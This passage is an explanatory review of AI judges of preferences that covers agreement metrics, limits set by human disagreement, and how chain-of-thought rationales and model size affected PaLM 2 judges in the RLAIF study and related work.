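# Chain-of-thought prompting and model scale in AI judges of preferences

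## What an AI judge does and how its agreement with people is measured

An AI judge is a language model that assesses text in place of a person, either by picking the better of two answers or by scoring a single answer. Researchers often call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). They turned to it because chatbots write long, open-ended answers that no simple program can mark, and because human raters are slow and expensive. A judge is useful only so far as its verdicts match those of people. Developers commonly improve the match by asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict or by using a larger model.

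*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, in which an AI judge compares two summaries of a Reddit post. The user's girlfriend is in another country and has yet to begin college, and the user fears she will fall in love with someone else. The first summary describes an amazing relationship and attributes the user's insecurity to a "lack of college graduation". The second states that she has not begun college and that the user worries about her meeting someone new. The prompt tells the judge that it is an expert rater of summaries, defines four criteria (coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality), supplies the post and both summaries, and asks which summary is better and why. The judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, chose the second. Part of its explanation was false, because it criticized the first summary for saying that the girlfriend graduates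 from college, which that summary does not say. Most people might still choose the second summary.

The final prompt ends where the judge must write "1" or "2", and the experimenters record the model's probability of writing each. These two probabilities form the judge's verdict distribution. For example, a distribution of 0.4 and 0.6 means a mild preference for the second response.

Developers use judges to evaluate models and to train them. For evaluation, they give two chatbots the same questions and count how often the judge prefers each one's answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a well-known test of this kind with 80 two-turn questions, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 human raters. For training, developers use the judge's choices as labels to train a reward model, which scores answers.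 They then use reinforcement learning to adjust another model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a judge supplies the labels and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do. AI labels are appealing largely because they are cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, labeling a pair of summaries cost about 6 cents with AI and 67 cents with people, excluding the cost of training annotators and setting up the judge.

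### Formats, rationales and model size

An AI judge can compare two responses in one prompt (pairwise judging) or score each response alone (pointwise judging, which Zheng and colleagues call single-answer grading). Pairwise judging requires many more comparisons as the number of systems grows, since 10 chatbots make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Pointwise judging needs only one score per answer, but it can miss small differences between two good answers, and its scores may shift when the developer changes the judge model. Researchers can treat the response with the higher pointwise score as the preferred one, which lets them measure both formats against the same human choices.

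Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A judge's written reasoning, called a rationale, discusses the responses and comes before the verdict. The instruction varies between studies. Lee and colleagues asked the judge to discuss the two summaries, while Zheng and colleagues, for mathematics and reasoning questions, asked it to solve the problem itself before grading. Both are called chain-of-thought prompting, though the second instruction makes sense only when a question has a solution.

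Model scale is the size of the judge, measured by its number of parameters, the numerical weights set during training. The effect of scale is easiest to isolate within one model family, because models from different developers also differ in their data and training methods. Developers train a thinking model, typically by reinforcement learning, to reason at length before it answers, so unlike a prompted model, it needs no instruction to do so.

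### Agreement, kappa and rank correlation

Suppose that a test set holds D pairs of responses and that a person has marked the better response in each. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that the judge assigns to response j in pair i, and let hᵢ be the response that the person chose. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge's more probable choice is also the person's:

agreement = (1/D) Σᵢ 1{argmaxⱼ Pᵢⱼ = hᵢ}

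Here argmaxⱼ picks out the response with the larger probability, and 1{·} equals 1 when the condition inside the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Lee and colleagues call this quantity "AI labeler alignment". The formula discards the judge's confidence, so a distribution of 0.6 and 0.4 counts the same as one of 0.99 and 0.01. The result is also an estimate from a sample. With 3,000 pairs and agreement near 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 3000), or about 0.8 percentage points, so a one-point difference between two judges may be noise unless the comparison takes into account that both saw the same pairs.

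The measured agreement depends heavily on how ties are counted. On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, judging pairwise, agreed with human raters on 85% of votes when ties and inconsistent verdicts were dropped, and on 66% when they were kept and inconsistent verdicts were counted as ties. Two humans agreed with each other on 81% and 63% of votes, respectively. Part of the drop occurs because random guessing scores 50% with two possible verdicts and 33% with three. Dropping ties also removes the closest comparisons, which are the hardest to judge.

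Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from two raters who choose independently, each with their usual frequency of each label, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When both raters pick each response half the time, the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.5, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. When each rater gives the same one label 90% of the time, as might happen with a label like "harmless", pₑ rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.17. This imbalance is less of a problem in pairwise tests that shuffle the order of the responses, because each position then wins about half the time.

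Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) lists raw agreement and Fleiss's kappa for the human raters in several datasets. For a sample of 120 MT-Bench comparisons with three possible verdicts, raw agreement was 0.66 and kappa was 0.49, which implies a chance level of almost exactly one third. For yes/no questions about climate articles, raw agreement was much higher (0.79), but kappa was only somewhat higher (0.57).

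Scored tasks need a different measure, rank correlation, which compares how the judge and a person order the answers. A judge that scores every answer two points higher than the person does never matches the person's score but puts the answers in the same order. Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that the two order alike minus the share they order differently, so it runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, a tau of 0.6 means that they order 80% of the pairs alike. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the judge's ranks and the person's. Neither measure detects uniform generosity in a judge, which does no harm when ranking systems but matters when a fixed score decides whether an answer passes.

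### The limit that human disagreement sets

People often disagree about which answer is better, which limits how often any judge can agree with them. For the summaries in their study, Lee and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that human raters agree with one another 73–77% of the time.

Take 75% as a round figure. Assume that each pair has a majority view, meaning the choice that most of the rater population would make, and that each rater independently reports it with probability q. Two raters agree if both report the majority view or both report the minority view, so

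q² + (1 − q)² = 0.75

and q = (1 + √0.5)/2, or about 0.854. Now imagine an ideal judge that gives the majority view every time. It matches a single rater only when that rater also reports the majority view, which is about 85% of the time. No prompt and no larger model can recover the remaining 15 points under these assumptions, because the variation is in the labels.

The calculation assumes that there are two possible verdicts and no ties, that raters err or differ independently, that the human label comes from one rater drawn from the same population, and that the judge has no information about who that rater is. If raters had lasting personal tastes and the judge had information about them, it could do better than 85%. The calculation also assumes that q is the same for every pair, which is false. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more realistic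 model in which each pair has a hidden preference score that sets the probability of each human verdict.

The limit is lower when some pairs are harder to judge than others. Suppose that raters are unanimous on half the pairs and split evenly on the rest. Two raters still agree 75% of the time, but the ideal judge now matches a single rater on all of the first half and half of the second, or 75% of all pairs. For any mixture of easy and hard pairs with the same agreement between raters, the limit is between 75% and 85%. The limit is higher if the label is a majority vote. If q is 0.854 on every pair, the majority of three raters matches the population's majority view about 94% of the time, so the same ideal judge would score 94% instead of 85%.

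GPT-4's 85% agreement with humans on MT-Bench is less impressive than it sounds, although it exceeds the 81% between humans. Zheng and colleagues reasonably take it to mean that GPT-4 sides with the majority of people. At 81% agreement between raters, the same calculation puts the limit somewhere between 81% and 89%, so a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other simply by following the common view more consistently than a single rater does. The gap is also small for the sample, since one figure is based on 859 votes and the other on 479. Lee and colleagues' comparison needs more caution. They set their best judge's 78% beside the 73–77% for humans, but they had kept only summary pairs on which the human annotator expressed high confidence. People probably agree more often on such pairs, so the limit there is probably higher.

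### Testing a judge against a panel of raters

A single agreement figure is not enough to decide whether a judge can replace a human rater. Calderon and colleagues propose deciding this with the alternative annotator test, which needs at least three human annotators and roughly 50 to 100 examples.

The procedure leaves out one annotator at a time. For each example, it computes the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out. Whichever has the higher share gets a point, and both get one if they tie. Averaging these points over all examples gives an advantage probability for the judge and one for the person. A paired t-test then checks whether the judge's probability exceeds the person's minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost and effort of using a model. The researcher repeats this for every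 annotator and corrects for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which holds the expected share of false positives to 5%. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators in these tests.

Calderon and colleagues prefer to compare judges by the average of each judge's advantage probabilities, because the number of annotators beaten is a coarse measure that can take only four values when there are three annotators. They tried six models and four prompting techniques on ten datasets. In the published version, they report that at least one model passed with some choice of prompt on nine of the ten. Passing is a fairly modest standard, since it means that the judge resembles the panel about as well as one of its members does, after the allowance for cost. A judge can pass even on a task where the members hardly resemble each other.

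### How many raters an item needs

Both the limit and the test require several human labels for the same item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed annotation budget between the number of items, N, and the number of raters per item, K. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human labels and generated two artificial models, one that drew its answers from the same distribution as the people and one with added noise. They then looked for the combination of N and K that could reliably distinguish the two models with the fewest labels. For every dataset, 1,000 labels were enough on at least one metric, and the combination with the fewest labels almost always had more than 10 raters per item, compared with the usual three to five.

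Whether to add items or raters depends on the metric. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that a researcher who scores a model against the majority vote generally gains more from extra items, while one who wants to capture the spread of opinion needs extra raters. Agreement as defined above is closer to the first case, so these results support collecting many labels on a subset of pairs, to estimate how much people disagree, rather than buying ten labels per pair for every test of a judge.

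The simulator in *Forest vs Tree* treated every label as independent, although one person usually rates many items and carries the same habits from one to the next. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real labels while keeping track of who gave them. For social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches, this raised the number of labels needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500, and one rater per item was the best choice in both cases. For chatbot conversations rated for safety, some metrics that compare whole distributions of labels needed 100 raters per item instead of 40. Confidence intervals that ignore rater identity are therefore likely to be too narrow. All of these studies used labels for toxicity, safety, offensiveness or the content of job-related tweets,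 so the exact numbers may not carry over to preferences between two responses.

### Preference labels and correctness labels

Disagreement among raters limits how well a judge can score against preference labels, which record which response a rater liked better. Many benchmarks for judges instead use correctness labels, which mark one response as better because of a fact that someone can check, such as the right answer to a sum or code that passes its tests. If the checking is sound, rater disagreement sets no limit and a perfect judge scores 100%. A score of 80% may therefore be close to the best possible on a preference benchmark but mean that the judge got a fifth of the cases wrong on a correctness benchmark.

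Several benchmarks come up often in work on judges. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 is a collection of rated responses. RewardBench, its successor RewardBench 2, and RM-Bench were designed to test reward models, while JudgeBench and LLMBar test judges directly.

| Benchmark | Kind of label | What makes one response better |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human preference | The votes of human raters, mostly graduate students |
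| HelpSteer2 | Human ratings | Annotators' scores for helpfulness and other qualities |
| RewardBench | Mixed, largely correctness | Correct code or mathematics in some parts; curated chat and safety pairs in others |
| RewardBench 2 | Largely correctness | Mostly checks on facts, mathematics and exact instructions |
| JudgeBench | Correctness | A right answer against a wrong one |
| LLMBar | Correctness | Whether the response follows the instruction |
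| RM-Bench | Largely correctness | A sound response against one with an error |

The boundary is less clear than the table suggests. Three of MT-Bench's eight categories are reasoning, mathematics and coding, so many of its human votes concern answers that are either right or wrong. Raters will usually vote against an answer if they notice an error in it, but may reward the more fluent answer if they miss the error. A judge that gets better at arithmetic can therefore agree with people more often on a preference benchmark without getting better at predicting taste.

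## The experiment that varied both the prompt and the judge's size

Lee and colleagues at Google Research measured how a judge's agreement with people changes with the prompt's wording and the model's size. The first version of their paper, in 2023, covered only summaries, and the version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 added two dialogue tasks. Researchers still cite the work, though often for its training results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, for example, cites it as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback at much lower cost. All the judges were versions of PaLM 2, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the figures are a baseline for later work but a poor guide to how well a judge can do today.

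### How the judge produces a label

The prompt has up to four parts: a preamble that sets the task, optional solved examples, the post with its two summaries, and a short ending that cues the answer. Lee and colleagues wrote two preambles. The short one tells the model it is an expert rater and asks which summary is better. The detailed one, used in the Reddit example above, first defines the four criteria in words that closely follow OpenAI's instructions to the people who labeled the same data. Both prompts end with "Preferred Summary=".

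A softmax turns the log-probabilities of "1" and "2", written ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, into a verdict distribution that sums to one:

P("1") = exp(ℓ₁) / (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂))

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.30, "2" a probability of 0.45 and everything else the remaining 0.25, the softmax returns 0.4 and 0.6.

To elicit a rationale, the experimenters replace the prompt's ending with an instruction to consider the four criteria and explain which summary is better. The model writes its explanation by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. Rationales could run to 512 tokens but averaged only 61, or roughly 45 words. The experimenters then join the prompt, the rationale and the original ending into one text, feed it back to the model, and compute the softmax as before. The label comes from these probabilities, not from the wording of the rationale. A rationale that favors the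 second summary should make "2" much more probable, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the label will match the rationale.

Finally, the experimenters swap the two summaries and repeat the whole procedure, with a new rationale. For summaries A and B, the probability that the judge prefers A is the average over the two orders:

P(A) = ½ [P("1" | A shown first) + P("2" | B shown first)]

Suppose the judge gives summary A a score of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. The judge preferred the first summary both times, but A's average score is 0.65, so the final label is A. Averaging therefore produces a winner even when the judge's preference changes with the order, whereas Zheng and colleagues counted such cases as ties. Lee and colleagues used one rationale per order because they had found that sampling many and averaging the results lowered agreement.

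### The three sets of human labels

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected the summary labels at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They filtered about 3 million Reddit posts, each with a summary by its author, down to 123,169. Paid raters compared two summaries of a post, written by language models or by the post's author, and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Most pairs went to a single rater. The full set has about 92,000 comparisons.

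The two dialogue tasks use Anthropic datasets in which each example contains a conversation and two possible replies from an AI assistant. People marked the more helpful and honest reply in one dataset and the less harmful reply in the other. All three datasets contain preference labels, although raters can object to fairly definite faults, such as an inaccurate summary or a reply that assists a crime.

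To save time, Lee and colleagues measured agreement on random samples of roughly 3,000 to 4,000 examples per task. The 2023 version of their paper lists 2,851 examples for summaries, with the same agreement figures as the later version. The confidence filter described earlier applied only to summaries.

### What the prompts changed

The table gives the agreement of the largest judge, PaLM 2 L, under each prompt. In cells with two figures, the first is without a rationale and the second is with one.

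| Preamble and solved examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, none | 76.1% → 77.5% | 67.8% → 69.1% | 69.4% → 70.6% |
| Short, one | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Short, two | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed, none | 77.4% → 78.0% | 67.6% → 67.8% | 70.1% → 70.1% |
| Detailed, one | 76.2% → 77.4% | 67.6% → 67.4% | 71.5% → 69.9% |
| Detailed, two | 76.3% → 76.8% | 67.3% → 67.4% | 71.6% → 69.2% |
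| Detailed, eight | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

With the short preamble and no examples, a rationale raises agreement by 1.4 points for summaries, 1.3 for helpfulness and 1.2 for harmlessness. With the detailed preamble, the gains are only 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0. Lee and colleagues conclude that a rationale generally improves agreement, and it does so for summaries in all four comparisons. They note that for the dialogue tasks it helps only with the short preamble. Averaged over the four comparisons, a rationale raises agreement by 0.9 points for summaries and about 0.4 for helpfulness, but lowers it by 0.7 for harmlessness, where agreement falls by 1.6 points with one solved example and 2.4 with two.

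On summaries, the gains from the detailed preamble and the rationale seem to overlap. Separately they add 1.3 and 1.4 points to the basic prompt, but together they add 1.9 rather than the full 2.7. This may be because the instruction to write a rationale mentions coherence, accuracy and coverage, which the short preamble does not. Part of the 1.4 points could then come from telling the judge what to look for rather than from the reasoning. The 0.6 points that the rationale adds to the detailed preamble are a cleaner estimate of its effect, because that preamble defines the criteria with or without a rationale.

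Solved examples mostly did not help. On summaries, adding eight of them cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Lee and colleagues checked that the prompts still fit within the model's input limit. To test whether they had chosen poor examples, they also ran the short prompt ten times, each with one randomly selected example. The best run reached 76.1%, the same as the short prompt with no example. They suggest that the judge may already understand the task well enough that examples distract it.

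When a prompt asks for rationales, its solved examples contain rationales too, and the judge copies their format. The example for summaries scores each summary out of ten on every criterion and justifies each score in a sentence. For the post about the girlfriend who has yet to begin college, this format led the judge to write a longer assessment that did not repeat the false claim about her graduating. But agreement over the whole sample was 77.4%, compared with 78.0% for the shorter, free-form rationales.

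Harmlessness is the exception. The best prompt for it, at 72.1%, has the short preamble, two solved examples and no rationale. In the paper's text, this prompt's advantage over the basic prompt is given as 1.7 points, but the figures in the table, 72.1% and 69.4%, differ by 2.7 points. The error is probably in the text, since 72.1% is close to the 71.7% for one example.

The wording of the harmlessness prompt may explain why examples help on this task. The preamble is an instruction to choose the *most harmful* response, yet the prompt ends with "Preferred Response=". A model that reads "preferred" literally would pick the safer reply, the opposite of what the experimenters want. The solved examples remove the ambiguity. In one, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the reply that explains how is marked as the "preferred" response. If so, the 2.7 points come from clarifying a confusing prompt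 and would shrink with better wording, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

### Which of these differences exceed sampling error

Most of the differences between prompts are small enough that they could be due to which examples were sampled. By the formula in the previous section, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for 3,500 pairs and 78% agreement, and nearer 0.8 for the dialogue tasks, where agreement is closer to 70%. If two prompts had been tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1.0 point. A difference would then have to reach about 2 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the gains from a rationale is that large.

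This test is too strict, because both prompts judged the same pairs. Some pairs are easy and some are hard, and a sample that happens to contain many easy ones raises both scores together without affecting the difference much. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the standard error from the differences on individual questions, which is equivalent to

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B)

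where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores, with each pair scoring 1 if the judge matches the person and 0 if it does not. The higher the correlation, the smaller the error.

When only two verdicts are possible, a pair that gets the same verdict under both prompts adds nothing to the difference in accuracy between them. The standard error of that difference is approximately √(d/n), where n is the number of pairs and d is the share with different verdicts. Suppose that adding a rationale changes the verdict on 10% of 3,500 pairs, or 350. A gain of 1.4 points then means that about 200 verdicts change from wrong to right and about 150 from right to wrong. The standard error is √(0.10/3500), or about 0.5 points, so the gain is well over two standard errors and clearly significant.

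Lee and colleagues do not report how often the verdicts differed, but the formula gives the largest share of changed verdicts at which each gain would still be significant. The 1.4-point gain on summaries is significant if the rationale changed fewer than about 18% of verdicts, which is plausible. The 0.6-point gain under the detailed preamble is significant only if the rationale changed no more than about 3%, which seems unlikely because the prompt makes the model write a paragraph first. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller by pairing the results and averaging over repeated answers, so rerunning this comparison this way could probably show whether the gains are real without many more human labels.

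These calculations treat every pair as independent. If several pairs in the sample involve the same Reddit post, the true errors are larger. In one of Miller's examples, a reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error. Lee and colleagues also identified their best prompts on the same examples they used to report agreement, which tends to exaggerate the top-ranked prompt's lead.

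Some effects are large enough to pass the stricter, unpaired test. The loss from eight solved examples is about seven standard errors, and the 2.7-point gain from two examples on harmlessness is about 2.5. The 2.4-point drop from asking for a rationale on harmlessness also passes, at 2.2 standard errors, but it deserves some suspicion because it is the largest of twelve comparisons. Averaged over the three tasks, the gain from a rationale is 1.3 points with the short preamble and 0.3 points with the detailed one, each with an unpaired standard error of about 0.6. So there is decent evidence that asking for a rationale improved a bare prompt by a point or so, but little evidence that it improved a prompt that already explained the task.

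### Judge size and position bias

Lee and colleagues compared three sizes of PaLM 2 as judges of summaries, using the detailed preamble with a rationale and no solved examples. They also recorded how often each judge chose the same position after the two summaries swapped places, and so preferred a different summary.

| Judge | Agreement | Same position chosen in both orders | Position favored in those cases |
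|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% | Second (99%) |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | Second (91%) |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% | First (94%) |

Agreement rose by 11.1 points from XS to S and by another 4.2 from S to L. These steps are about ten and four standard errors, even without pairing, so size had a much clearer effect than anything in the prompt except the eight solved examples. On summaries, the largest judge with the most basic prompt (76.1%) did better than the middle one with the best prompt (73.8%). The paper does not give parameter counts for the judges, so the rate of improvement with size cannot be calculated. For reward models that they trained on the human labels, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters raised accuracy by about 1.8 points and doubling the training data raised it by about 1.1.

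PaLM 2 XS, the smallest judge, has a severe position bias. It chose the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs, so its choice on those pairs depended on the order of the summaries rather than their content. In 99% of these cases, it chose the second position. A judge that answered at random would also choose the same position in both orders half the time, but it would favor the first and second positions equally. PaLM 2 L had a much milder bias toward the first position, so a correction for one judge, such as always discounting the second response, could make another judge worse, while averaging over both orders works for either.

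Averaging does not recover a good verdict, however, when the judge has hardly any view apart from the position. Lee and colleagues suggest that position bias may partly explain why smaller judges agree less with people, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose that the averaged verdict is no better than a coin toss on pairs where the judge chose the same position twice, and that every judge, whatever its size, matches people on 80% of the other pairs. The expected agreement is then

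- XS: 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.8 = 63.2%
- S: 0.21 × 0.5 + 0.79 × 0.8 = 73.7%
- L: 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.8 = 74.6%

The first two figures are very close to the measured values. Position bias could therefore account for nearly all of the gap between XS and S, but for only about one of the four points between S and L. The other three points would have to come from better judgment of the summaries. The assumptions are generous to the smallest judge, because the 44% of pairs on which it was consistent are probably the easiest ones, and a stronger judge might score well above 80% on them. Position bias also results partly from weak judgment, since a model that cannot tell two summaries apart has little besides their order on which to base a choice.

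The experiment varied prompt and size separately. All the prompts in the earlier table ran on PaLM 2 L, while the smaller judges ran with a single prompt and only on summaries. The results therefore don't show whether a rationale would have helped PaLM 2 XS more than it helped PaLM 2 L, or would have harmed it, or whether size matters as much for helpfulness and harmlessness as for summaries.

### Whether 78% matches human agreement

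Lee and colleagues conclude from the 73–77% human agreement rate that their best judge, at 78%, performs well in absolute terms. The human figures come from Stiennon and colleagues, whose measure was slightly different. Their paid raters agreed with the project's researchers 77% (±2) of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% (±4) of the time. They calculated both figures without considering how confident people were, and excluded comparisons on which someone was indifferent. They also used only pairs of summaries written by the same small model, which are often similar in quality and therefore hard to rank.

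Human agreement on this task varies too much for a single figure to serve as the standard. Stiennon and colleagues put it at about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons and about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Raters agreed 72% of the time across the training data, from which Lee and colleagues drew their sample. So without the confidence filter, the judge would compare slightly more favorably with human raters than it does in the paper.

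The filter has a larger effect in the other direction, because it removed hard pairs from the judge's test but not from the human figures. One of the published comparisons is between two summaries of a post about a bride-to-be who dreads shopping for a dress without her mother. The first summary says she has doubts about trying on dresses, though she never quite expresses them. The second says only that she expects to cry and offend her future mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses most of the post. Four raters chose the first summary and three chose the second. A rater would probably report low confidence on such a pair, and Lee and colleagues would then have excluded it.

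Stiennon and colleagues give a rough idea of how people would score on the remaining pairs. They set a confidence threshold for each rater so that labels above it would agree with the researchers' own choices 80% of the time on average. Lee and colleagues say their filter follows this procedure, although their cutoff may not have been equally strict. If it was, the human figure to compare with 78% is about 80%. By the reasoning in the previous section, if members of a population agree 80% of the time, an ideal judge could reach between 80% and 89%. PaLM 2 L would then be a little below that range.

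Even in a fair comparison, exceeding the rate at which human raters agree with each other would be a modest achievement. The larger of two reward models that Stiennon and colleagues trained in 2020 had only 6.7 billion parameters and could not explain its choices. On pairs written by the small model, it matched individual raters 70.8% of the time, while raters matched each other 68.6% of the time.

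The two-point gap is too small to show that PaLM 2 L was worse than a person, because the 80% is a target for agreement with researchers and was not measured on the 2,851 pairs. But given the gap, there are no longer grounds for saying that the judge had reached the human level. A direct test would need a second person's verdicts on the same filtered pairs, which Lee and colleagues do not report.

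## When asking a judge to explain itself raises agreement

In Lee and colleagues' experiment on summaries, asking the judge for a rationale raised agreement by 1.4 points when the prompt did not define the criteria and by 0.6 points when it did. Results on other tasks range from large gains to clear losses. The effect depends on how clear the criteria are, how capable the judge is and how hard the responses are to tell apart.

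### What a rationale can add

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A judge that must answer "1" or "2" immediately makes the whole comparison in a single pass through its network. If it writes an explanation first, that text becomes part of the input for the verdict. It can assess coherence, accuracy and coverage in turn, write that one summary omits the main complaint, and then use that observation in choosing between the summaries.

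The advantage is easiest to see when a question has a right answer. One MT-Bench question gives f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2). A judge that first writes 32 − 18 − 14 = 0 can reject a confidently worded solution that arrives at 4. Without that calculation, the judge has to rely more on how the solution looks.

A rationale may only be a defense of a choice the model was going to make anyway, and readers cannot easily tell, because such a defense can be convincing. When a human rater's choice on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. The raters considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. The judgment may have alerted them to something they had missed, or it may have persuaded them to give up a sound choice.

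A rationale can also leave out qualities that matter to raters. People may prefer a reply for its tone or tact, which are harder to describe than a factual error. A judge that writes three sentences about accuracy may then give accuracy more weight than the raters did, and agree with them less often than if it had answered without explaining.

A rationale can also be useful without being true. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's method for training an assistant to avoid harm, using written principles and AI labels in place of human labels for harm. In one stage, a model criticizes its own reply and then revises it. The researchers read samples from their 52-billion-parameter model and found that the criticisms were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revised replies were still generally less harmful. When the researchers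 skipped the criticism and asked for a revision directly, small models produced worse revisions, while large ones did about as well as before. Revising a reply is a different task from judging one, but the result suggests that a flawed critique can still help a model identify the right problem.

### Solving the problem before grading it

The largest early gain was in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to elementary problems it could solve when asked separately. They showed GPT-4 pairs of answers from two much weaker models to 10 mathematics questions, with each pair in both orders, for 20 cases. They counted a case as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

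With the default prompt, GPT-4 failed in 14 of the 20 cases. It failed in 6 when instructed to solve the problem itself before grading, and in only 3 when the experimenters had it solve the problem in a separate prompt and then gave it that solution as a reference answer.

The separate prompt probably helps because GPT-4 writes its own solution before seeing any wrong ones. When the prompt already included the answers, GPT-4 often repeated their mistakes in its own working. A judge's reasoning is therefore not an independent check on answers the judge has already read.

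The experiment is very small, with 10 questions each counted twice to make 20 cases. If the order of the answers made no difference, the default prompt failed on 7 of 10 questions and solving first failed on 3 of 10, a difference that could be chance. The experiment also counts only one kind of error, so it can't show whether solving first made GPT-4 reject more correct answers. And since the labels are for correctness, the results are little evidence about questions on which people have different preferences.

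Later judges use the same idea. The judge in Arena-Hard, an automated test that ranks chatbots, is told to write its own answer before comparing the two responses, although both are already in the prompt. In *JudgeBench* (2024), GPT-4o used this prompt to judge pairs in which one response was right and the other wrong, and its scores ranged from 51% to 75% across categories. GPT-4o may have been unable to solve many of the problems, in which case telling it to solve them first could not have helped much.

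### When the prompt already defines the criteria

A judge that is given no criteria can develop its own as it writes a rationale. Writing one helps less when the prompt already supplies good criteria. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) tested this in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* by removing the criteria.

The researchers used BIGGENBench, a benchmark with nine kinds of task, including instruction following, tool use and reasoning. Its handwritten criteria specify what to assess and what a response must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. The full prompt also contains a reference answer worth 5. GPT-4o scored each response individually, either after writing feedback or without explanation. The researchers then calculated the correlation between its scores and those of human raters, both for a single score from greedy decoding and for the mean of five sampled scores.

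| Prompt contains | One score: direct → with rationale | Mean of five: direct → with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.636 → 0.635 | 0.664 → 0.666 |
| Criteria only | 0.612 → 0.614 | 0.641 → 0.638 |
| Reference answer only | 0.507 → 0.571 | 0.570 → 0.591 |
| Neither | 0.378 → 0.466 | 0.422 → 0.487 |

Asking the judge for a rationale makes essentially no difference when the prompt contains the criteria. It helps when the criteria are missing, and helps most when the reference answer is missing too. For the mean of five direct scores, removing both the criteria and the reference answer lowers the correlation by 0.242, and a rationale restores only 0.065 of that, or about a quarter.

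Averaging several direct scores can partly replace a rationale. When only the criteria are missing, the mean of five direct scores (0.570) does about as well as a single score with a rationale (0.571). One reason may be that a mean can capture a judgment between two whole scores, such as 4.5. But when both aids are missing, the mean of five direct scores does worse than one score with a rationale. Yamauchi and colleagues recommend clear criteria and an average of direct scores, which costs less than generating explanations.

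The criteria can be short. Describing only the lowest and highest scores worked at least as well as describing all five. A developer deciding whether to pay for a rationale on every item might first try adding two sentences of criteria to the prompt.

These results fit the pattern in Lee and colleagues' data, although they come from pointwise rather than pairwise judging. The comparison with and without a rationale also used only GPT-4o, so it cannot show whether a weaker judge would still need to work through the criteria in writing.

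### Strong judges gain more on misleading pairs

Bai and colleagues compared judges of different sizes on 438 pairs of replies. They had written 221 of the pairs for earlier work, but newer models chose the better reply well over 90% of the time, so the team added 217 harder pairs. Most of these were subtle tests of harmlessness, including some in which an evasive reply should lose to one that is harmless and helpful. The researchers wrote the pairs and decided which reply was better, so the test measures agreement with them rather than with a broad group of raters.

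Asking for a rationale significantly improved accuracy for the larger models. Sampling five rationales and averaging the probabilities improved it slightly more. Lee and colleagues found the opposite when they averaged over several rationales. The further gain here may be partly noise, since an accuracy near 90% on 438 pairs has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

A much broader test gives less reason to expect that asking a judge to explain itself will raise agreement. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) introduced JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels for more than 70,000 items. The tasks include rating translations, summaries and dialogue, checking arguments, and identifying toxic comments. Most require a category or a score, and few resemble a choice between two chatbot answers.

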